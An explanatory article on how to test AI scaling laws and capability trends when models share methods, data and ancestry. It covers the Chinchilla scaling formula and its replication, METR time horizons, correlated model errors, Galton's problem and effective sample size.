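# Testing AI scaling laws and capability trends when there is only one history of AI

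## What is being tested and why there is only one lineage

Researchers forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely by fitting curves to past results. Some curves relate a model's accuracy to the resources used to train it. Others plot the capabilities of the best models against their release dates. Both kinds inform investment and policy, and both can fit the data very well, with dozens of models from many developers lying close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

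The dozens of models on a chart of that kind are not independent tests of one rule, because their developers read the same papers, train on much of the same text, buy similar chips and hire one another's staff. Systems linked by shared methods, data, people or direct descent form a *lineage*. If one new training method lifts every model released in a given year, ten points above the old line reflect a single event. The effective sample size (the number of independent observations that would carry as much information) is then smaller than the number of points on the chart. Researchers also cannot rerun the development of AI to check whether the line would be the same.

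### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or its compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The standard example for language models comes from the AI company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

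L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word); lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would still have, since no one can guess every next word of a text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

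Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling a model's size cuts the size penalty by about 21%, and doubling its data cuts the data penalty by about 18%. The formula also gives a prediction for any particular model. Here it is for two of DeepMind's own, Gopher and the later Chinchilla:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
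|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two models needed about the same amount of computation. The formula predicts that the one with a quarter of the parameters will perform better, because Gopher had far too little data for its size. DeepMind trained Chinchilla to check this, and it beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test made of exam-like questions. DeepMind also gave Chinchilla a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), which lowered the loss by itself, so the change in model size and data may not explain all of the improvement. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, also disputed the published values of the formula's coefficients.

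The formula contains no date. It describes the result if someone trains a model of a certain size on a certain amount of data in a certain way, not which models developers will build. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule minimises training loss only for a fixed training budget. Some developers deliberately go far past that ratio because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run than a larger one.

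### Capability trends

A capability trend is a curve fitted to a measure of what AI systems can do, plotted against release date. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, estimated the rest, and ran each AI system about eight times on each task. Then, for each system, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that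 keeps a predicted success rate between 0 and 1:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve (unrelated to the β in the scaling law), and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half. On this curve, a hypothetical system with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour task. That slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

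METR uses release dates only in the last step, when it plots each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope of that line gives a doubling time, about seven months in the original data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a later version of the data with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They stress that a horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which instruments measure directly. They also found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer for people, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the chart shows both as tenfold gains.

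A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and deals with a different difficulty. Benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, wear out: within a few years the best models score near the maximum, and newer models take newer tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index, which places all models and all benchmarks on one scale:

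score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible pairs. Despite these gaps, two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if each shares benchmarks with a third model.

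The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both using one benchmark, WinoGrande, which they gave a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. (The published ECI rescales these numbers.) As with time horizons, the fit doesn't use dates, so the steady rise appears only when someone plots capability against time.

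A scaling law can fail while a capability trend holds, and vice versa, although people often conflate the two. If developers stopped increasing their spending on compute, the capability trend could flatten while the scaling law still accurately predicted the loss of every model they trained. A new technique applied after the main training run could steepen the capability trend without changing the scaling law for that run.

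### What frontier systems share

Nearly all the leading language models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Their developers train them on large parts of the public internet, mostly with Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's tensor processing units. Models within a single study are even more alike. Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models with one basic architecture on Google's chips, and used one text collection for the main fit.

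Developers also make similar choices because they follow the same published methods. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published an earlier scaling law implying that developers should put most of any extra compute into larger models and little into more data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. AI21 Labs then used 300 billion for Jurassic, DeepMind used 300 billion for Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia used 270 billion for a model three times the size of GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the common figure to Kaplan's paper and GPT-3's training setup, and they argue that all these models were trained on too little data. Five organisations built the four models, but their choices about how much data to use were close to a single decision.

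People also carry methods with them when they change labs. Kaplan and two of his co-authors, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, and Arthur Mensch, a lead author of the DeepMind study, co-founded Mistral AI. Developers also train some models on the outputs of others, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates of algorithmic progress because such a model's own training compute understates what went into it.

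Outsiders cannot always see these links. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If errors were random, two models would agree a third of the time on a four-option question. Two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of their shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8%, although they have no publicly stated connection. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, and between more accurate models. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the pattern among accurate models, because two models that both give the right answer would then be counted as making the same error.

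*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These figures overstate the effect of shared training, because a surprising outcome pushes all competent forecasters' errors in the same direction. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) corrected for base rates in a study of 300 writing systems and still found that its four models misjudged the same features in the same direction, although they differed in which scripts they knew well.

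### Where the claim is too strong

AI models are related to different degrees, so treating them all as a single observation would be as wrong as treating them all as independent. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) groups models by how much they differ. The most closely related differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Others share an architecture but have small differences in recipe. The most distant differ substantially in data, training procedure or architecture, as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 do.

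Developers also specialise, so their systems are not interchangeable despite a shared history. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than expected from their overall capability. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Diffusion language models depart further from conventional designs. Most language models produce one token after another, whereas diffusion models start from masked or noisy text and refine many positions together. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the Hoffmann formula to these models and obtained similar exponents, but the best use of a given compute budget required 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data and a correspondingly smaller model. The form of the law therefore carried over, but not the recommended balance between data and model size. This is better evidence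 than another conventional model would give, though the researchers still borrowed the formula and the fitting method from the same literature.

A more radical alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture proposed by Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate who argues that models built to predict tokens cannot reach human-level intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes LeCun's architecture as one that would learn abstract representations of the world through observation. METR's chart covers only language models, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos, so it gives no evidence about how fast a design like LeCun's would improve.

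### Three questions for a test

A researcher who tests a scaling law or capability trend may be asking whether it describes the past, whether it predicts the next system, or whether it would have held if AI had developed differently. It is easy to mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to another.

Describing the past is the easiest, because the curve only has to pass close to the existing points. Such a curve supports interpolation, which is prediction inside the range of the data, such as estimating the loss of a 5-billion-parameter model from runs at 1 billion and 10 billion. Extrapolation is prediction outside that range. Hoffmann and colleagues' experimental models stopped at about 16 billion parameters, and the largest of their nine fixed compute budgets was less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's, so the forecast for Chinchilla was an extrapolation. A curve that interpolates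 well may still extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Hoffmann formula describes the full set of original runs well, but that its predictions for larger runs get worse the more their compute exceeds that of the runs used to fit it.

Researchers test whether a curve predicts by holding some data out of the fit and comparing the curve with those data afterwards. Ho and colleagues did this when they related their capability scores to METR's time horizons. They fitted the relation on a random 60% of the models and checked it on the other 40%, and it accounted for about 85% of the variation. A random split is a fairly easy test, however, because the fitted models may include both older and newer models closely related to a held-out one.

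A backtest is harder to pass. Researchers fit the curve to data up to a past date and then predict what followed. When Ho and colleagues cut their data off at September 2024, the straight line slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date as a worst case because it fell just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model, so the misses amount to a single surprise, probably with the same cause.

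The available data can't directly show whether a curve would hold under a different history, because every point comes from the history that took place. This matters in practice because the future may differ from the past in the same ways an alternative history would have. Ho and colleagues warn that their extrapolation does not account for what drives the trend, and that slower growth in compute could bend it. Sarma and colleagues add more generally that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

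Researchers can change one factor at a time and check whether the scaling trend still holds. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on computer code separately. In both cases the best model size still grew roughly with the square root of compute, as it had on the full text collection. But both datasets were parts of that collection, and the same team trained the models with the same methods, so the analysis tested little besides a change of text.

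## What counts as independent evidence

Anthropologists ran into the problem of related data points in the nineteenth century. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, a comparison of marriage and descent customs in 350 societies, to the Anthropological Institute in London. He took the associations between customs to show that societies shift from tracing descent through mothers to tracing it through fathers as they become more complex.

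The statistician Francis Galton objected to a comparison of societies on the grounds that they might not be separate cases. Two peoples may share a custom because both inherited it from a common ancestor, or because one borrowed it from the other. If ten neighbouring societies took a rule from one source, the rule arose once, and counting it ten times exaggerates the support for any theory of why it arose. Researchers now call this Galton's problem. It applies to AI because models can also share traits through inheritance or borrowing. When a developer trains an existing model further, the new model inherits many of its strengths and faults, and developers also borrow published training methods.

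### Shared ancestry in biology and linguistics

Biologists compare species in much the same way, for instance to learn how brain size rises with body size. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that the usual statistical methods assume independent data points, but species are not independent because they share ancestors. Researchers who use these methods anyway overstate the significance of their results. In his worst case, which a University of British Columbia lecture uses to teach the point, 40 species fall into two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits are strongly correlated across all 40 species but unrelated within each group. The correlation comes entirely from one old split, after which one group happened to have higher values of both traits.

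Felsenstein's remedy, independent contrasts, analyzes the differences between species instead of the species themselves. For each trait, a biologist subtracts one sister species' value from the other's. This difference reflects only what has changed since the two species separated, so it is independent of the difference within any other pair. The biologist divides it by the square root of the time the two have had to diverge, because distant relatives usually differ more. The biologist then replaces the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor and repeats the procedure one step down the tree. Forty species yield 39 contrasts, and the old split in the worst case supplies only one of them. The method assumes that the tree is correct and that traits drift at random along its branches.

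The same reasoning explains why convergent evolution, in which separate branches evolve the same feature, is such good evidence. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately, so the features their wings share are better evidence of what flight requires than the similarities among thousands of bird species, which inherited their wings from one ancestor.

Linguists face this problem because related languages are not independent evidence. In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) corrects two correlations for shared ancestry, and only one passes. The one that fails is between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct speech sounds. Across 1,182 languages, the two tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.39, which would almost certainly be real if the languages were independent. Jäger placed the languages on a family tree built from word lists and estimated whether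 the two traits changed together along its branches. The correlation between the changes was −0.04, with a margin of error that included zero. Only the differences between whole language families still showed a link, which he attributes to geography and historical accident.

His other case concerns prefixes and prepositions. Of 36 strongly prefixing languages in the sample, 33 had prepositions, compared with 45 of 214 strongly suffixing ones. (Most of the rest put such words after the noun.) This association held between families and also along the branches. Languages that changed in one respect tended to change in the other, and they did so in separate branches. The correlation between these changes was 0.35, with a wide margin of error (0.07 to 0.62). But Jäger's models do not correct for borrowing between neighbouring languages, so they address only half of Galton's objection.

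A plot of benchmark scores against training compute could mislead as the speech sounds did. Developers with the most compute may also have the best data and engineers, so scores could rise from one developer to the next even if compute had little effect. Looking for the same rise among each developer's own models corresponds to looking along the branches.

### Effective sample size

In the simplest case a formula gives the cost of relatedness. Suppose that n observations each have variance σ² and that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is:

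Var(average) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent observations it would be σ²/n, so the second bracket measures the loss of information. Survey statisticians know it as the design effect, which Leslie Kish defined for samples that come in clusters. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 50 models with a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 5.9 and the effective sample size is about 8.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 25.5 and the 50 models provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

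| Number of models | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 83.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit (1/ρ) | 100 | 10 | 2 |

As the number of models n grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between models. At ρ = 0.1, going from 50 models to 500 adds little more than one independent observation.

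Some models are more closely related than others, but the formula still works for an average if ρ is the mean correlation over all pairs. Fifty models in five unrelated families of ten, with a correlation of 0.9 between models in the same family, have an effective sample size of 5.5, or roughly one per family.

The formula applies to an average, but scaling laws and capability trends describe slopes. An error that affects all models equally doesn't change a slope. If a faulty answer key lowers every model's benchmark score by three points, the trend line moves down three points but stays just as steep. Likewise, a flaw that added 0.05 to the loss of every model in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments would raise E, the constant in their scaling law, without changing the exponents α and β. In such cases, 50 models with ρ = 0.5 can give a very precise estimate of a slope, even though they estimate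 an average no more precisely than two independent models would.

A shared cause that changes over time is much more harmful. Suppose real ability adds 10 points a year to models' scores, and test questions leaking into the training data add another 2. The fitted slope is then 12 points a year. More models from the same years make that estimate more precise without moving it towards 10, and the error doesn't show in the scatter around the line. Only data in which the leak is absent, or grows at a different rate, can separate its effect from real ability. A shared cause that wanders up and down, as in a random walk, makes the slope less certain than it looks.

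Researchers can correct the margin of error for clustering only if they have enough clusters. In *GYROval*, a study of cultural values in 20 language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) put the usual minimum at about 50. They count each model as one cluster and note that with 11 to 20 models, a statistical test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. If the real clusters are model families or lineages, a chart of leading systems has even fewer.

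A researcher also can't use just any published correlation as ρ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a mean correlation of 0.77, which would make three AI forecasters equivalent to 1.2 independent ones under the formula, but measuring their errors against the same outcomes inflates that correlation. If two forecasters picked unrelated random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions where half the answers are yes, their errors (forecast minus outcome) would still correlate at 0.86. For a trend, the relevant correlation is between the models' distances from the trend line, which agreement on individual questions does not measure.

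### How closely language models are related

Developers of proprietary models rarely disclose their models' ancestry, but some of it is visible in the text the models write. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applied methods from population genetics to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, treating a fragment of text as a gene and each continuation of it as a variant of that gene. Each model continued 128 fragments from collections of mathematics and computer code, 32 times per fragment, and the researchers compared the first four characters of every continuation. The fragments had to allow for different continuations. Every model writes "you" after "May the force be with", for example, so that fragment can't help distinguish between them.

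The similarity of two models, A and B, is:

S(A, B) = Σ P_A(a|g) P_B(a|g) / √(Σ P_A(a|g)² × Σ P_B(a|g)²)

P_A(a|g) is the share of model A's continuations of fragment g that begin with the characters a, and each sum runs over all fragments and all continuations. S is 1 if the two models produce every continuation equally often and 0 if they never produce the same continuation. A standard algorithm from genetics then turns the similarities into a family tree of the models.

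Yax and colleagues checked the method on descendants of Mistral 7B, an open model, whose history is known. The method recovered the true branching pattern of five of them from their outputs on mathematics. When it used code instead, it found the right structure but put the root in the wrong place. Among the full set of models, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were mixed together, although different organisations built them. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the trees reflect shared training data as well as descent.

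Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict models' scores on six benchmarks. They trained a simple statistical model on all but one family at a time and tested it on the family left out. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average, and the similarities accounted for about 48% of the variation in scores. The correlation was nearly as high within a single family (0.64), so the similarities predicted differences within families as well as between them.

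This result could arise because models with a common origin have similar abilities. It could also arise because capable models, whatever their origin, continue a mathematical argument correctly and therefore in similar ways. The same ambiguity affects the evidence about shared mistakes.

### Shared origins or hard questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. The Hugging Face data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Random guessing would give 13%, as most of the questions had ten options. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they matched 60% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

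The researchers then estimated how much of the agreement was associated with a shared company, a shared architecture or high accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. It was about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, the increases were about 2 points for a shared company and 13 or 14 for higher accuracy. The Helm analysis had no data on architecture or size, which developers of proprietary models often withhold, so the accuracy estimate may partly reflect their effects.

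The researchers conclude that better models are converging in their mistakes. Their measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong, so it doesn't depend on how often they fail on the same question. Shared difficulty with hard questions therefore can't explain the agreement between accurate models on its own. Models that guessed at random on hard questions would still choose the same wrong answer only a third of the time on Helm.

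A more careful version of the argument does work. Some questions have one wrong option that tempts anyone who half understands the subject, and accurate models make most of their mistakes on these questions. Suppose two weak models both fail 40 ordinary questions, on which they guess, and 20 questions with a tempting wrong option, which both choose. Their answers match on 56% of these 60 questions. Two strong models that both fail only 5 ordinary questions and 15 tempting ones match on 83% of those 20. Agreement rises with accuracy in this example even if the strong models share no data or methods. The researchers acknowledge that their measure does not account for near-misses or differences in difficulty.

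In a simulated job market from the same work, twenty language models ranked applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews from 20 firms. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, the share expected from five or six independent rankings. But some applicants were probably unsuited to the job, and models with no common history would have rejected them too.

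Models from the same company or with the same architecture agree more than equally accurate models without those links, and tempting wrong options do not explain the difference. This extra agreement is good evidence of shared origins, but it is much smaller than the overall rate of agreement. A comparison with human test-takers would help explain the rest. If people choose the same wrong options as often as the models do, the questions could be the cause, although the models may have learned common misconceptions from human writing.

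### Degrees of independence

Data used to test a scaling law or a capability trend are rarely fully independent of the original data. The two sets usually share some causes but not others. The table lists seven candidates for independent evidence, ordered from least to most independent.

| New evidence | Shared causes it removes | Shared causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Chance in the starting parameters and the order of the data | Data, architecture, code, chips, team, benchmarks |
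| New model size | Accidents peculiar to the sizes already tested | The whole recipe, including settings tuned at other sizes |
| Another developer | In-house code and data, one team's habits and errors | Published methods, web text, chips, benchmarks, staff who change jobs, training on rivals' outputs |
| Another architecture | Properties peculiar to the transformer | Data, training procedure, chips, the formula chosen in advance |
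| Non-language data | Properties of human text, leaked test questions in that text | Architecture, training procedure, chips, research community |
| Another technology | Everything specific to machine learning | Economic growth, investment cycles, a preference for studying technologies that succeeded |
| Animal brains | Human engineering, web text, computer chips | Physical limits, the structure of the natural world, common ancestry among the animals |

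Evidence from a distant system is harder to interpret because that system may follow different rules. If a second random seed gives a very different loss, the original measurement was unreliable, but researchers can't conclude anything about the loss of language models if the cost of solar panels stops falling. Evidence from another technology can show how often smooth trends of a certain length continue, which helps a forecaster who knows little about the causes of the trend in AI, but it can't confirm the exponents of a scaling law. Evidence from another architecture or kind of data is more relevant to those exponents, because researchers can fit the same formula and compare the results.

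Animal brains are the closest thing to a second lineage of intelligent systems. They evolved without the web text and researchers that AI models depend on, and brains that are large for the animal's body size evolved more than once. Crows and apes both have them and can solve unfamiliar problems, though the ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago. If ability rose with the number of neurons at a similar rate in both groups, and that rate resembled the one in AI models, it would be hard to explain the match by anything AI developers share.

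Comparing AI with animal brains is hard because animals have no common measure of performance comparable to a language model's loss, and biologists cannot count an animal's experience in tokens. Larger animals also have larger brains partly because they have larger bodies to run. Galton's problem applies here too. A hundred primate species descend from one ancestor, so the number of separate origins of a large brain matters more than the number of species. AI is not wholly independent of brains either, since the designers of early neural networks borrowed ideas from neuroscience. At best, researchers could use brains to test whether ability rises regularly with size, but not to test a doubling time, because brains have no release dates or research budgets.

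### Systems, measurements and analysts

The table covers the independence of systems, but measurements can be related too. The two leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* have different operators and mostly different models, yet both draw on questions from MMLU, so a flaw in those questions could affect both results. Repeating a measurement also has limited value. Didenko and colleagues describe an analysis in which taking 20 samples per question instead of one raised a reliability score only from 0.347 to 0.365, because the new samples used the same questions and wording. In their own tests of cultural values, changing the role, topic, language and sampling settings left the ranking of the models largely intact but moved absolute scores by more than 20% of the scale. A trend line through scores from different versions of a test could therefore contain jumps caused by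 changes in the test rather than differences between the models.

Evidence is also less independent when the measuring instrument is related to the system it measures. Researchers often use one language model to mark the answers of others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this practice and found that each judge scored weaker models too high, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company. Models better than the judge scored too low, because the judge marked correct answers as wrong when it would have missed them itself. A chart of progress based on one fixed judge would therefore tend to understate improvement.

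Having independent analysts is different from having independent data. Jäger analysed the same 1,182 languages in three ways and got a correlation of 0.39 when he treated them as independent, −0.07 when he looked within families and −0.04 along the branches of the language family tree. Only his assumptions about how the languages were related changed. A second team can likewise find an arithmetic mistake, a bad assumption or a poor fitting method in published work. Ten teams that agree about one dataset still have only one dataset, and they may all have learned the same methods or copied the same code. But reanalysis is far cheaper than training new models, because it needs little more than the published results and a computer.

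## Refitting published scaling laws

To refit a scaling law, a researcher takes the model sizes, token counts and losses from someone else's experiments and fits the formula again. This tests whether the published conclusion follows from the data. Refitting adds no new models, so a law that is confirmed by every refit can still fail to predict the losses of later models.

### Two rules for dividing compute

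A developer with ten times as much compute can train a larger model, use more data, or do some of both. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 that, as Hoffmann and colleagues summarise it, calls for a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 166 times larger and 6 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann's gives 32 times as much of each.

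*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, describes two attempts to explain the disagreement. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced both rules in their own training runs by adjusting which parameters they counted, the warm-up and decay of the learning rate, and the tuning of other training settings. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually raise it gradually at the start (warm-up) and lower it later (decay). Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song (2024) also traced much of the gap to the choice of which parameters to count.

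The disputed parameters are mainly in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out of their parameter counts. Its share of the parameters shrinks as models grow. Li and colleagues' smallest model has about 12 million parameters outside the table and 22.5 million in it (roughly 50,000 tokens with 448 numbers each). In their 1-billion-parameter model, the table adds only about 9%. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

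A warm-up of fixed length also distorts the comparison, because it takes up much of a short training run and hardly any of a long one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that choices of this kind affect small models most. Small models fix the lower end of the fitted line, so an error there changes its slope.

The share of the gap that comes from how parameters are counted is less certain. When Li and colleagues refitted Porian and colleagues' runs without the embedding parameters, the law changed substantially, and more so at larger scales. But Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters on thoroughly tuned models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and all six gave reasonable laws. They mainly checked whether a usable law appeared, which is an easier test than whether the best division of compute stays the same. Porian and colleagues' evidence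 is also limited, since they used only 16 training runs.

Refitting could have settled only part of this dispute. Anyone with the results can recount the parameters, but the warm-up can't be removed from a finished training run, so Porian and colleagues had to train new models.

### Recovering Hoffmann's data from a chart

Hoffmann and colleagues published a chart of their runs but not the numbers behind it. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the numbers from the chart. The PDF stored the chart as vector graphics, which record the exact position and colour of every dot. A dot's horizontal position gave the training compute, its vertical position the model size, and its colour the loss. The colour scale had 256 shades, so the team could read each loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and left five out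 of the main fit. Those five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

The published coefficients fitted these runs badly, mostly because of rounding. The paper gives β, the exponent for data, as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. Because the formula raises the number of tokens to this power, the rounded value makes the data penalty 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. Restoring the missing digits closed 87% of the gap in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, between the published fit and the best one.

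The rest of the gap came from the search for the best coefficients. The fitting software adjusts the coefficients step by step and stops when further improvement becomes negligible. Hoffmann and colleagues used the average error per run instead of the total, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the software stopped too early. One of the study's lead authors confirmed the mistake after the first version of the replication appeared.

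The same mistake made the published margins of error far too narrow. In the Hoffmann formula, the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power a = β/(α + β). The paper's interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455, came from bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the runs, refitting the formula to each and measuring how much the answer varies. Because the software barely moved from its starting point, nearly every sample gave the same answer. The Epoch AI team's 80% interval was about fifty times wider. The team calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

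The table applies three versions of the formula to two models, one inside the range of the original runs and one far outside it, both with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Coefficients | E | A | α | B | β | Loss at 1 billion parameters | Loss at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 2.58 | 1.80 |
| Published, full precision | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 2.53 | 1.79 |
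| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 2.53 | 1.88 |

At 1 billion parameters, the published coefficients at full precision and the refitted ones predict almost the same loss. The refit has a higher E, the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, but a smaller data penalty, and the two differences cancel out. At 1 trillion parameters, with a million times the compute, they no longer cancel. The published coefficients predict a loss of 1.79, which no model could reach under the refit because it is below the refitted E of 1.82. The refit predicts 1.88, a gap of 0.08 before rounding. With the published coefficients, a model of about 139 billion parameters would reach a loss of 1.88 with a fiftieth of the compute.

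At Chinchilla's compute budget, the published coefficients imply an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. That ratio also agrees with two other methods in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, training models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of data and comparing models of different sizes at fixed compute. The refit therefore supports the paper's main conclusion, that model size and data should grow together.

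All three methods rely on one team's training runs, though, and the fixed-compute method also has its own flaw. It fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and takes the lowest point as the best model size. Czech and colleagues (2026), summarised in *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), found that this can bias the estimate when the tested sizes are not centred on the best one.

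The refit is uncertain too. For training runs of 10^26 operations or more, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Some coefficients are even less certain. When the Epoch AI team put the five excluded runs back, B rose from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, but the best ratio rose only to 25.6 tokens per parameter. The recommended ratio is therefore much more trustworthy than the value of B, at least near Chinchilla's scale.

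### Choices that change the answer

Few scaling laws have had this kind of check, partly because papers often leave out what a checker would need. Li and colleagues counted what the 51 papers in their survey provided:

| Information provided | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
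| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

To refit the scaling laws in two papers out of three, other researchers would have to extract the data from a chart or train the models again. Many papers also don't report how many data points they used. Most that do used fewer than 50, and the lowest number was four.

To find out how much the missing details matter, Li and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann formula to three datasets: the runs recovered from Hoffmann's chart, Porian's runs, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They varied one choice at a time, and each choice affected at least some of the fits.

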